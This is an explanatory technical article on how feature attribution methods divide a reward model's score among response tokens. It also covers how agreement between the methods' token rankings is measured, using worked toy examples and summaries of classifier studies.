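# Disagreement among feature attribution methods on the same reward score

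## Reward scores and the methods that divide them among tokens

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score, which estimates how much people would prefer that response to others. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage in which a language model learns to write responses that score well. They also use reward models to pick the best of several sampled responses. A response of two hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) may score 3.1, but the score does not show whether it came from the correct answer, the polite opening or the bulleted list.

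Feature attribution methods split a reward score among the tokens of a response and return an attribution, a list with one number per token. Several are in common use, most of them older than the reward models they are now applied to. They can rank different tokens highest for the same response and score. Explaining why requires knowing what kind of quantity a reward score is and what each method computes.

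### How a reward model produces a score

The usual recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, starts from a pretrained language model and swaps its output layer. A language model ends in a layer that rates every entry in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A reward model has a linear head there instead: one vector of weights $w$ and a bias $b$. The transformer (the network architecture behind nearly all current language models) processes prompt and response together and builds a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, at every token position. The head uses only the hidden state at the last position, often that of the end-of-sequence marker:

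$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}}(x,y) + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) works with one open model of this type, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has 32 layers and a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

Only the head of the network is linear. Nadaf uses this linearity to write the score as a sum of contributions from the network's layers, treating the final normalisation step as part of $w$. Linearity does not provide a similar sum over tokens. At the last position, only the last token's embedding (the vector that stands for a token at the input) enters directly. Every other token affects the score through attention, the operation by which one position takes in information from other positions, and by the top layer that information has been mixed many times. Dividing the score among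 tokens therefore requires a rule, and each method below uses a different one.

A standard reward model is trained on comparisons between responses and gives each whole response one score. Outcome reward models instead predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning.

A training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, where a person or another AI system made the choice. The Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of pairwise comparison, turns two scores into a probability of preference:

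$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 88 per cent. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

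### What preference data leave open

Only differences enter the loss, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Take any function $C$ of the prompt alone and add it to the score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + C(x) - r(x,y_2) - C(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and every preference probability, and with it the loss on every conceivable training pair, stays exactly where it was. More data of the same kind cannot help. Nor can rankings of more than two responses: *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, contains a proof that the factor $e^{C(x)}$ cancels from the ranking probabilities too. The same paper proves that $r$ and $r'$ lead to the same optimal language model in RLHF.

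So a raw score has no natural zero. A score of 3.1 does not by itself mean that a response is good, or that it is better than a response scoring 1.4 on another prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combines several reward models, for instance by taking the median of their scores, which makes no sense if the offset $C(x)$ differs between models. The training loss therefore includes a small multiple of $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$, which pulls the two scores of each pair towards a sum of zero. This sets a zero, but only by convention. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this arbitrary offset.

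The constant also matters when a score is compared with a fixed standard. *KTO* (2024) presents a training method modelled on how people weigh gains and losses from a reference point. It includes a theorem that, with the reference point held fixed, two reward functions can agree on all preferences and on the optimal language model and still imply different distributions of human value. An attribution with a fixed baseline can have the same problem when the prompt is part of what it explains.

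Suppose two reward models agree on every preference pair, but the second adds 5 points whenever the prompt contains the word "please". Deleting "please" from the prompt lowers the second model's score by 5 points more than the first's, so an attribution of the raw score will give the word a large credit in the second model and perhaps none in the first. The attribution correctly reflects the trained network's offset $C(x)$, but that offset is a by-product of initialisation and the path training took, and it carries no information about what people preferred.

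For most methods, $C(x)$ does not affect the attributions of response tokens. It does not vary with the response, so it drops out of any derivative with respect to a response token and out of any difference between two scores for the same prompt. The exceptions are methods that multiply a token's share by the raw score.

### Attributing a score and attributing a margin

A user who wants to know why a reward model ranked one response above another is asking about the preference margin,

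$$m(x; y_1, y_2) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

and not about either score alone. For prompt tokens the choice between score and margin matters a great deal. $C(x)$ cancels in the margin, so the prompt's attributions now depend only on quantities that the training data constrain. In the example above, "please" contributes 5 extra points to both scores and nothing extra to the margin. Gradients, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values (all defined below) are linear in the function they explain, which means that a prompt token's attribution for the margin equals its attribution for the first score minus its attribution for the second.

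Attributions for response tokens change less. A token of $y_1$ appears only in the first term, so under the same linear methods it keeps its attribution, and the tokens of $y_2$ keep theirs with the sign reversed. Attributing only the chosen response's score gives the right numbers for that response but leaves out the rejected response, which may have lost because of one bad sentence.

Another option is to use the rejected response as the reference input for the chosen one. A method whose attributions sum to the difference in score between an input and its reference will then divide exactly the margin among the positions where the responses differ. The two texts must line up token by token, so this works for a pair that differs in a word or two but not for two freely written answers.

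Attributing the margin is also better than attributing the probability $\sigma(m)$. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the margin times $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, and at a margin of 5 points that factor is below 0.7 per cent. Under a plain gradient, this doesn't change the order of the tokens, but it makes their values tiny where the reward model is most confident.

### Baseline, completeness and a toy case

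In the formulas, the prompt is fixed and the response has $n$ tokens with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, written together as $E$. The reward score is $R(E)$, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of token $i$.

A baseline is a reference input $E'$ against which a method measures contributions. For text, common candidates are the embedding of the padding token (a filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length) or a vector of zeros. An attribution is complete if

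$$\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i = R(E) - R(E')$$

so that the tokens' shares account for the whole distance between the actual score and the score of the baseline, with nothing left over. And an attribution is signed if it separates tokens that raised the score from tokens that lowered it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods for predictive models in general, use the toy function $R = x_1 x_2$, evaluated at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, which is useful for telling the methods apart. It can be read as a small reward model that gives a response 1 point if it contains both "New" and "York" and 0 if either is missing. Each $x$ is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent.

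### Methods that use gradients

The plain gradient $g_i = \partial R / \partial e_i$ shows how fast the score changes when one nudges the embedding of token $i$. It is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, so the user has to collapse it into one number, and a common choice is its length:

$$\phi_i = \lVert g_i \rVert$$

A length is never negative, so this attribution is unsigned. It needs no baseline and is not complete. It requires access to the model's weights, one forward pass to compute the score, and one backward pass to compute the gradients for all tokens at once. In the toy case, both words get 1.

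A gradient's weakness is that it measures only the effect of small changes around the current input. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which climbs steeply from 0 and then flattens. Going from $x=0$ to $x=1$ raises the function by 0.993, but its gradient at $x=1$ is only 0.034. This effect, called saturation, makes a feature responsible for nearly all of the output look irrelevant.

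Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the embedding itself, as an inner product:

$$\phi_i = e_i^\top g_i$$

The result is signed and requires no extra computation. It is a linear approximation of how the score would change if the embedding shrank to zero, so the method has a baseline (the zero embedding) even though its users never choose one. The approximation is exact, and the attribution complete, only if the score is linear in the embeddings. The toy function is not linear, and the method gives each word 1, for a total of 2, when there is only 1 point to divide. Saturation also affects this method.

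Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (e_i - e_i')^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial R}{\partial e_i}\big(E' + \alpha(E - E')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over $K$ points on the line replaces the integral, and Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 as the typical range for $K$. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so the method needs $K$ times as much computation as a plain gradient. The attributions are signed, and they are complete up to the error of the sum. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ changes, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over tokens of $(e_i - e_i')^\top \partial R/\partial e_i$. Integrating the score's rate of change from 0 to 1 gives $R(E) - R(E')$, and integrating the sum over tokens gives the sum of the attributions, so the two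 are equal. Users can therefore check $K$ with little extra computation, because if the attributions do not add up to the difference in score, there are too few points. For the flattening function above, the integral recovers the full 0.993.

In the toy case, with both words absent from the baseline, the gradient for each word is $\alpha$ at the point $\alpha$ on the line. The average is one half, so "New" and "York" get half a point each. If the baseline already contains "New", the attribution becomes 0 for "New" and 1 for "York", even though the function and the input are the same. Sarpong and Commey call both answers valid, each relative to its baseline. Their arithmetic is right, but the user of a reward model still has to decide what a response with "nothing in it" should look like, and no theorem determines that choice.

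With text, the points between baseline and input are blends of embeddings, such as a vector partway between padding and "York", and these blends usually don't correspond to any token. The average gradient therefore depends largely on how the reward model behaves on kinds of input that were absent from its training data.

### Attention from the final position

In each attention layer, a position forms a weighted average over the positions it can draw on, and the weights are positive and sum to one. Since the reward head uses the last position only, the weights of that position in the final layer look like a ready-made measure of how much each token mattered. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take these weights, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads to get $\alpha_i$, rescale them to sum to one over the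 response, and multiply by the score:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\; r(x,y)$$

The network has computed the weights anyway, so the method adds almost no cost. It does need access to the model's internals.

Multiplying each token's attention share by the raw score gives every token the sign of the total, so the method cannot show that one phrase helped and another hurt. The credits sum to the raw score, not to a difference from a baseline. Random weights that sum to 1 would give the same total, so the sum is not evidence for the method. Using the raw score also makes the credits depend on the arbitrary $C(x)$. If a response scores 0.8 and its two tokens have attention shares of 0.7 and 0.3, their credits are 0.56 and 0.24. An equivalent reward model that scores every response to this prompt 1 point lower gives this response −0.2, and the credits become −0.14 and −0.06. The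 order of the two tokens reverses even though the model's preferences are the same. Ranking tokens by their attention weights alone avoids this.

The output of attention is the sum of $\alpha_i v_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ and $v_i$ is a vector computed from the hidden state at that position. The weight leaves out the effect of $v_i$, so a position with a large weight contributes little if its $v_i$ barely moves the score. By the final layer, the hidden state at each position also holds information from other tokens. The toy function has no attention-based attribution because two networks can compute the same product with different attention weights.

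### Methods that remove tokens

Leave-one-out is the most direct approach. Replace one token, score the response again, and record the change:

$$\phi_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a null token, which replaces the original token to approximate its absence without changing the length. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), which applies the method to process reward models, uses the padding token from the reward model's own vocabulary. The method gives each token a signed attribution and needs 201 forward passes for a response of 200 tokens. It needs no gradients, so it works even on a reward model available only through a paid interface, provided it accepts the null token as input.

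This method is not complete. In the toy case, removing either word lowers the reward by the whole point, so each word gets 1 and the total is 2. Redundancy has the opposite effect. If a response contains the same correct statement twice and one is enough for the reward model, removing either doesn't change the reward, so both get 0.

The method of removing a token also affects the measured change in score. Deleting the token shifts every later token one place to the left, so the change reflects differences in length and position as well as the token's content. Hiding it with the attention mask (the list that marks which positions count as real text) can make code read the score from the wrong position. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds the last position by counting the unmasked tokens and subtracting one, which is correct when all the padding is at the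 end. But masking a token in the middle lowers the count by one, so the code takes the score from the second-to-last position.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many tokens at once. It draws random masks $z$, lists of zeros and ones that determine which tokens stay, scores each masked response $E_z$, and fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_z \pi(z)\Big(R(E_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i} \phi_i z_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

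The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. The kernel $\pi$ gives more weight to some masks than to others, usually to those that leave most of the text in place, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated solutions. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, ran LIME on reward models of one and three billion parameters. With $M$ masks, LIME requires $M$ forward passes and uses only the resulting scores. The attributions are signed, and the fit does not force them to be complete. They vary from run to run because the masks are random. The baseline is whatever text fills the masked positions. On the toy function, with all four possible masks weighted equally and no penalty, LIME gives each word one half.

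Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present and null tokens fill the other places. Now build up the response from nothing by adding its tokens one at a time in some order $\pi$, and note how much the score changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value averages this change over all $n!$ orders:

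$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \Big[v\big(\text{Pre}_i^\pi \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(\text{Pre}_i^\pi\big)\Big]$$

$\text{Pre}_i^\pi$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. In the toy case, each word comes last in half of the orders and adds the full point in those orders, so each gets one half. Leave-one-out corresponds to using only the orders in which a token comes last.

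The Shapley value is signed and complete, with the all-null response as its baseline. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that it is the only rule satisfying four conditions: completeness, equal shares for interchangeable players, nothing for a player who never changes the outcome, and linearity in $v$. The theorem applies to a given $v$ and does not determine how to choose it. Sarpong and Commey describe the main alternative to fixed null tokens, which is to average over plausible ways of filling the gaps given the remaining words. The two choices agree only if the features are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence depend strongly on one another.

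Computing Shapley values exactly for a response of $n$ tokens takes $2^n$ scores, over a million for 20 tokens, so practitioners estimate them by sampling. The simplest method averages over $M$ random token orders. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is proportional to $1/M$. The attributions are complete for any $M$, because the changes within each order add up to the full difference in score. A hundred orders for a 200-token response still require about 20,000 forward passes.

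KernelSHAP gets to the same values by regression. It uses LIME's formula without the penalty and with the kernel

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of tokens that stay. With ten tokens, a mask that keeps a single one weighs 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five, and so does a mask that keeps nine. The weight becomes infinite for the full and the empty response, which amounts to requiring that the fit be exact there, and this is where the completeness comes from. LIME and Shapley values can therefore differ on the same reward model and the same masked texts through the weighting alone.

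Koo and colleagues also computed Shapley-style attributions for their reward models. Before using the attributions as training rewards, they passed them through a softmax, which makes every share positive, and multiplied the results by the raw reward score. This removes the attributions' original signs and preserves the ranking of the tokens only when the reward score is positive.

### Prefix differences

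The last method takes the tokens in the order in which they stand. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, credit each token with the change in score at the moment it appears:

$$\phi_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including token $t$. Most reward models derive from language models in which a position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at position $t$ is then the same whether or not more text follows, so applying the head at every position yields all the prefix scores from a single forward pass. Without access to hidden states one can submit the truncated responses one by one, at $n+1$ passes.

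The differences between successive prefix scores are signed, and they sum to $r(x,y) - r(x,\varnothing)$, the full score minus the score of the prompt alone, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The method is therefore complete, with the bare prompt as its baseline, and $C(x)$ cancels.

Prefix differences add tokens only in reading order, while a Shapley value averages over all orders. They also treat missing tokens as not yet written, while the Shapley value replaces them with null tokens. In the toy case, "New" gets 0 and "York" gets the full point. In general, the token that completes something gets the credit, and a word that sets up a later success gets none for it unless the score already rises when the word appears.

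Li and colleagues argue that a reward model naturally supplies a running evaluation at every position, but the Bradley-Terry loss only weakly supports this, because it constrains the head's output only at the end of a complete response. The intermediate scores may well be sensible, since the same network produces them, but this needs checking for each reward model. The end-of-sequence marker is likely to cause problems. If training always took the score there, the score may change sharply between the last word and the marker, and that change would not belong to any particular word.

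The table sets the methods side by side for a response of $n$ tokens.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Signed | Complete | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | No | No | None |
| Gradient times input | Weights | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Yes | Only if the score is linear in the embeddings | Zero embedding, implicit |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | $K$ forward and backward passes, $K$ typically 20 to 300 | Yes | Yes, up to numerical error | Chosen by the user, e.g. padding or zeros |
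| Attention from the final position | Attention weights | Almost nothing beyond scoring | No; all tokens take the sign of the score | No; shares sum to the raw score | None |
| Leave-one-out | Scores only | $n+1$ forward passes | Yes | No | Null token, one position at a time |
| LIME | Scores only | $M$ forward passes for $M$ masks | Yes | Not guaranteed | Whatever fills the masked positions |
| Shapley values | Scores only | $2^n$ forward passes exactly; about $Mn$ for $M$ sampled orders | Yes | Yes | Response with all tokens absent |
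| Prefix differences | Hidden states, or scores of truncated responses | 1 forward pass, or $n+1$ | Yes | Yes | Prompt alone |

These attribution methods give scores in different units. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and prefix differences are in points of reward, the length of a gradient is in points per unit of distance in embedding space, and a raw attention weight is a fraction. Comparing a token's score of 0.4 under one method with its 0.4 under another is therefore often meaningless, so researchers usually compare how the methods rank the tokens.

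## How agreement between two token rankings is measured

Comparing ranks avoids the problem of units, but there are several ways to measure how well two rankings agree, and one measure can show agreement between the same two attributions where another shows disagreement. An invented three-token response is short enough to check each measure by hand.

### A response with three tokens

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if the token is present and 0 if a null token fills its place, and suppose the reward score is

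$$R = 3a + 2b + c - 2.5ab$$

The full response scores 3 + 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 3.5. For example, $a$ and $b$ could be the openings "Certainly!" and "Of course!", and $c$ could be the answer. Each opening raises the score when it appears without the other, but their evidence of politeness overlaps, so together they add 2.5 points, less than the 3 that $a$ adds without $b$. The answer adds 1 point regardless of what surrounds it.

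For leave-one-out, removing $a$ lowers the score from 3.5 to 3, removing $b$ raises it to 4, and removing $c$ lowers it to 2.5. For the Shapley value, $a$ adds 3 points in the half of all orders where it arrives before $b$ and 0.5 in the half where it arrives after, so it gets the average, 1.75. The same calculation gives $b$ 0.75, the average of 2 and −0.5. Prefix differences follow the reading order, so $a$ gets its full 3 points and $b$ gets −0.5. The formula does not determine attention weights, so the weights in the last column are assumed.

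| Token | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Prefix difference | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.5 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| $b$ | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The first three columns differ only in how they assign the −2.5. Leave-one-out subtracts it from both $a$ and $b$, the Shapley value splits it equally between them, and prefix differences subtract it from whichever token comes later. Leave-one-out therefore leaves out the evidence that $a$ and $b$ share, because when one is removed, the other still supplies it. Its attributions sum to 1 point out of 3.5.

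If $a$, $b$ and $c$ can take values between 0 and 1, gradient times input gives the same values as the leave-one-out column, and integrated gradients from the empty response gives the same values as the Shapley column. These matches occur because the formula is linear in each token separately. A transformer is not linear in its token embeddings, so all of these methods can give different attributions on a real reward model.

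### Correlation over the whole ranking

Leave-one-out ranks the tokens $c, a, b$ from highest to lowest. The Shapley value and prefix differences both give $a, c, b$, and attention gives $b, c, a$.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the positions. If $d_i$ is the difference between token $i$'s ranks in the two lists, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Between leave-one-out and the Shapley value, $a$ and $c$ each move by one place and $b$ stays last, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. Between attention and the Shapley value, $a$ and $b$ trade first and last place, so the sum is 8 and $\rho = -1$.

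Kendall's rank correlation looks at pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same token of the two ahead, and discordant otherwise. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both rank $a$ and $c$ above $b$, but they disagree about the order of $a$ and $c$, so $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 0.33$. Kendall's coefficient, unlike Spearman's, converts directly to the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, which is $(1+\tau)/2$ when there are no ties. A $\tau$ of 0.33 means the methods agree on two pairs in three, and a $\tau$ of 0.1 means they agree on 55 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

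The Shapley value and prefix differences have a correlation of 1 on both measures, but one implies that $b$ helped the response and the other implies that it hurt. Rank correlations don't account for the sign or size of an attribution, so two methods can correlate perfectly and still disagree in a way that a user would care about.

Ties complicate rankings based on reward scores. Many large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent values between 2 and 4 only in steps of 1/64. If the score comes out in that format, leave-one-out changes smaller than a step round to either zero or one full step, and dozens of tokens get identical attributions. Spearman's coefficient then usually uses the average rank of the tied tokens, and the shortcut formula above no longer holds. Variants of Kendall's coefficient adjust the denominator.

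### Agreement on the top tokens

Someone who reads a response with highlighted tokens usually looks at a handful of them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement between explanations and turned the answers into six metrics. Four of them consider only the $k$ features (here, tokens) with the largest attributions in absolute value:

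- Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ tokens that appear in both lists. For tokens, another name is top-k agreement.
- Rank agreement counts a shared token only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared token only if both attributions have the same sign.
- Signed-rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

All four metrics divide the count by $k$. The remaining two, Spearman's coefficient and pairwise rank agreement, are computed over a set of features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings.

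The next table gives the results for the three-token response with $k = 2$. Under leave-one-out, $a$ and $b$ tie for second place at 0.5 and −0.5, so some entries depend on how the tie is broken.

| Pair of methods | Spearman | Kendall | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out and Shapley | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 1 or 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefix differences and Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
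| Attention and Shapley | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention and leave-one-out | −0.5 | −0.33 | 1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Whether attention or leave-one-out agrees more with the Shapley value depends on the metric. Attention ranks the tokens in the opposite order to the Shapley value, but their rank agreement is 0.5 because both rank $c$ second. Leave-one-out correlates positively with the Shapley value, but their rank agreement is zero.

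Rank agreement is especially sensitive to small differences in order. Suppose two methods order 200 tokens identically, except that one ranks a line break first and the other ranks it last. Every other token is then one place lower in the first method's list. With $k = 10$, feature agreement is 0.9 and rank agreement is 0. When rank agreement is low, the attributions can therefore be anywhere from unrelated to nearly identical, so it should be reported with feature agreement.

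### What unrelated rankings would score

The metrics have different chance levels. Two random rankings have an expected Spearman and Kendall correlation of 0, and an expected pairwise rank agreement of one half. For feature agreement, each token in one top-$k$ list has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the other, so the expected value is $k/n$. With 200 tokens and $k = 10$, random rankings share 5 per cent of their top tokens on average, or half a token. They share three or more less than 1 per cent of the time, so a feature agreement of 0.3 on such a response may look low but is well above chance.

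By chance, a given position holds the same token in both lists with probability $1/n$, so expected rank agreement is $1/n$ for any $k$, or 0.5 per cent for 200 tokens. The chance level of sign agreement depends on how often attributions are positive. If signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, it is half the chance level of feature agreement. If 90 per cent of the tokens are positive under both methods, signs match by chance 82 per cent of the time.

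The three-token example is too small to distinguish agreement from chance. Any two sets of two tokens drawn from three share at least one token, so the feature agreement of 0.5 between attention and the Shapley value is the lowest possible, and random rankings average 0.67. Three tokens also have only six possible orders, and a random order has a Spearman correlation of 0.5 or higher with a given ranking half the time.

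Because feature agreement depends on $k/n$, it also tends to be higher on short responses when $k$ is fixed, and to rise as $k$ increases. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, observed the same tendency with their own overlap metric on a text classifier, and proposed choosing $k$ separately for each input and method. Top-$k$ agreement is hard to interpret without knowing $k$ and the length of the text.

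Random rankings are a weak standard because two attributions may score above chance just by both giving little weight to commas and articles, without agreeing about the content of the response. Methods that sample, such as LIME, also rank tokens somewhat differently from one run to the next, which limits how closely they can match another method. If two runs of LIME on the same response share seven of their top ten tokens, a feature agreement of 0.6 between LIME and another method is close to the best one could expect.

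### Long responses and the order of unimportant tokens

Correlations over the whole ranking give every pair of tokens equal weight. In a response of 200 tokens, 17,955 of the 19,900 pairs (90 per cent) consist of two tokens outside the top ten, and only 45 consist of two tokens inside it.

Suppose two methods rank 200 tokens. They pick the same top ten in the same order, but order the other 190 at random relative to each other. The 1,945 pairs that involve a top token are all concordant, and among the remaining pairs the concordant and discordant ones cancel out on average, so the expected $\tau$ is 1,945/19,900, or about 0.10. A value this low suggests that the methods barely agree, even though their explanations would look the same to anyone who reads the highlights.

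Two rankings can also have a high Kendall's $\tau$ without sharing any top-ten tokens. This happens if the top ten tokens in a ranking of 200 move to the bottom and the order is otherwise unchanged. Only the 1,900 pairs that contain one moved token and one unmoved token are discordant, so $\tau$ is 0.81.

The order of the unimportant tokens is often meaningless, so even methods with something in common may not reproduce it. If 150 tokens all have attributions within 0.01 points of zero, sampling error in a Shapley estimate, or the rounding of a 16-bit score, determines much of their order. Full-ranking correlations on long responses can therefore be low for reasons unrelated to the tokens a user wants to know about.

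### Signed attributions against unsigned ones

Attention weights and gradient lengths are never negative, but leave-one-out, Shapley values and prefix differences can be. If an insult lowers the reward score by 4 points and has the largest attention weight, leave-one-out and attention both mark it as important. But when tokens are ranked from highest to lowest, the insult comes first under attention and last under leave-one-out. In the correlation, this is the greatest possible disagreement about one token.

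Attention weights can rank the tokens of a response exactly by the size of their effect on the reward score and still have a rank correlation of about zero with the signed effects. This happens when half of the tokens raise the score and half lower it, with effects of the same sizes in both halves.

The usual remedy is to rank the signed attributions by absolute value. In the three-token example, this changes Spearman's coefficient between attention and leave-one-out from −0.5 to 0, because $a$ and $b$ now tie. The coefficient between attention and the Shapley value stays at −1 because no Shapley value in the example is negative, so that disagreement is not caused by the signs.

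Ranking tokens by absolute value treats a token that raised the score by half a point the same as one that lowered it by half a point, although someone who asks why a response won wants to tell them apart. Sign agreement doesn't solve this when one of the methods is attention. If every attention weight counts as positive, sign agreement is only the share of top tokens that both lists contain and that the other method rates as helpful.

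### Measurements on classifiers

The large studies of agreement all use classifiers, models that assign an input to a class, such as positive or negative for a film review. Rank correlation first became prominent in this work as a test of attention. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace compared the attention weights of LSTM classifiers (recurrent networks that read a text token by token) with gradient times input and leave-one-out. They found weak Kendall correlations and concluded that attention is not explanation. Other researchers then modified the attention mechanism and presented its higher correlation with gradient methods as evidence that the attention weights were more faithful, meaning that they more closely matched what the model's output depends on.

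Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, examined whether the methods that served as the standard agreed with one another. They trained two kinds of classifier, a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer, on five English datasets. Two of these contain film reviews to label as positive or negative. Three contain pairs of texts, where the model has to decide, for example, whether one sentence implies the other. On 500 test examples from each dataset, they computed attention-based scores and five other attributions:

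- LIME, with 1,000 random masks per example.
- Integrated gradients, with the padding token as the baseline.
- DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through the network layer by layer.
- Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which build on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT respectively to approximate Shapley values.

For DistilBERT, they traced attention back to the input tokens with attention rollout, a procedure that combines the weights of all layers.

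Excluding comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, the mean Kendall correlation among the five non-attention methods was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Attention correlated weakly with these methods on both models (0.18 for the LSTM and 0.17 for DistilBERT), though on DistilBERT it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other.

Agreement was also lower on pairs of texts than on single texts, at least for the LSTM (0.23 against 0.42, with attention included). The highest values mostly came from methods that compute attributions in similar ways. For example, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP reached 0.97 on the LSTM for short film reviews. A shared theoretical basis did not ensure agreement, since Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values but had a correlation of only 0.04 on those reviews with DistilBERT.

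The metric could account for part of this disagreement. If the rankings kept their signs, the comparisons with attention suffer from the problem described above. The other five methods all have signs, so this problem cannot explain the low correlations among them. The long tail of unimportant tokens may account for some of the disagreement on the longer reviews, which run to 240 tokens, but not on the short ones, which are single sentences. In a sentence of 20 tokens, two methods that shared their top five and were otherwise random would still have a $\tau$ of about 0.4. For the short reviews on DistilBERT, the correlations between unrelated methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.29, so these methods must have differed on the important tokens as well.

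Krishna and colleagues extended the comparison to more kinds of data and to top-$k$ metrics. They used six methods that don't rely on attention: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. To keep sampling noise out of the results, they ran the sampling methods until the attributions stopped changing, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended.

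Their dataset with the fewest features was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants by seven features and labels them as at high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement at $k = 5$ were slightly higher than the other metrics. This pattern is expected by chance. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and it averages 0.71 for random rankings. The random average is 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement and 0.14 for rank agreement. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, which is more informative than the differences between metrics.

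On COMPAS, rank agreement fell as $k$ grew. It would have stayed constant for random rankings, so the methods agreed best about the very top of the list. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad across models and metrics, as did gradient times input with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found low rank agreement within single defendants. When they correlated the attributions of one feature across all defendants, most methods other than plain gradients matched closely. Two methods can agree on which defendants have a high attribution for age but disagree on whether age matters more than prior convictions for one defendant. Most comparisons of token rankings measure only agreement within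 one input.

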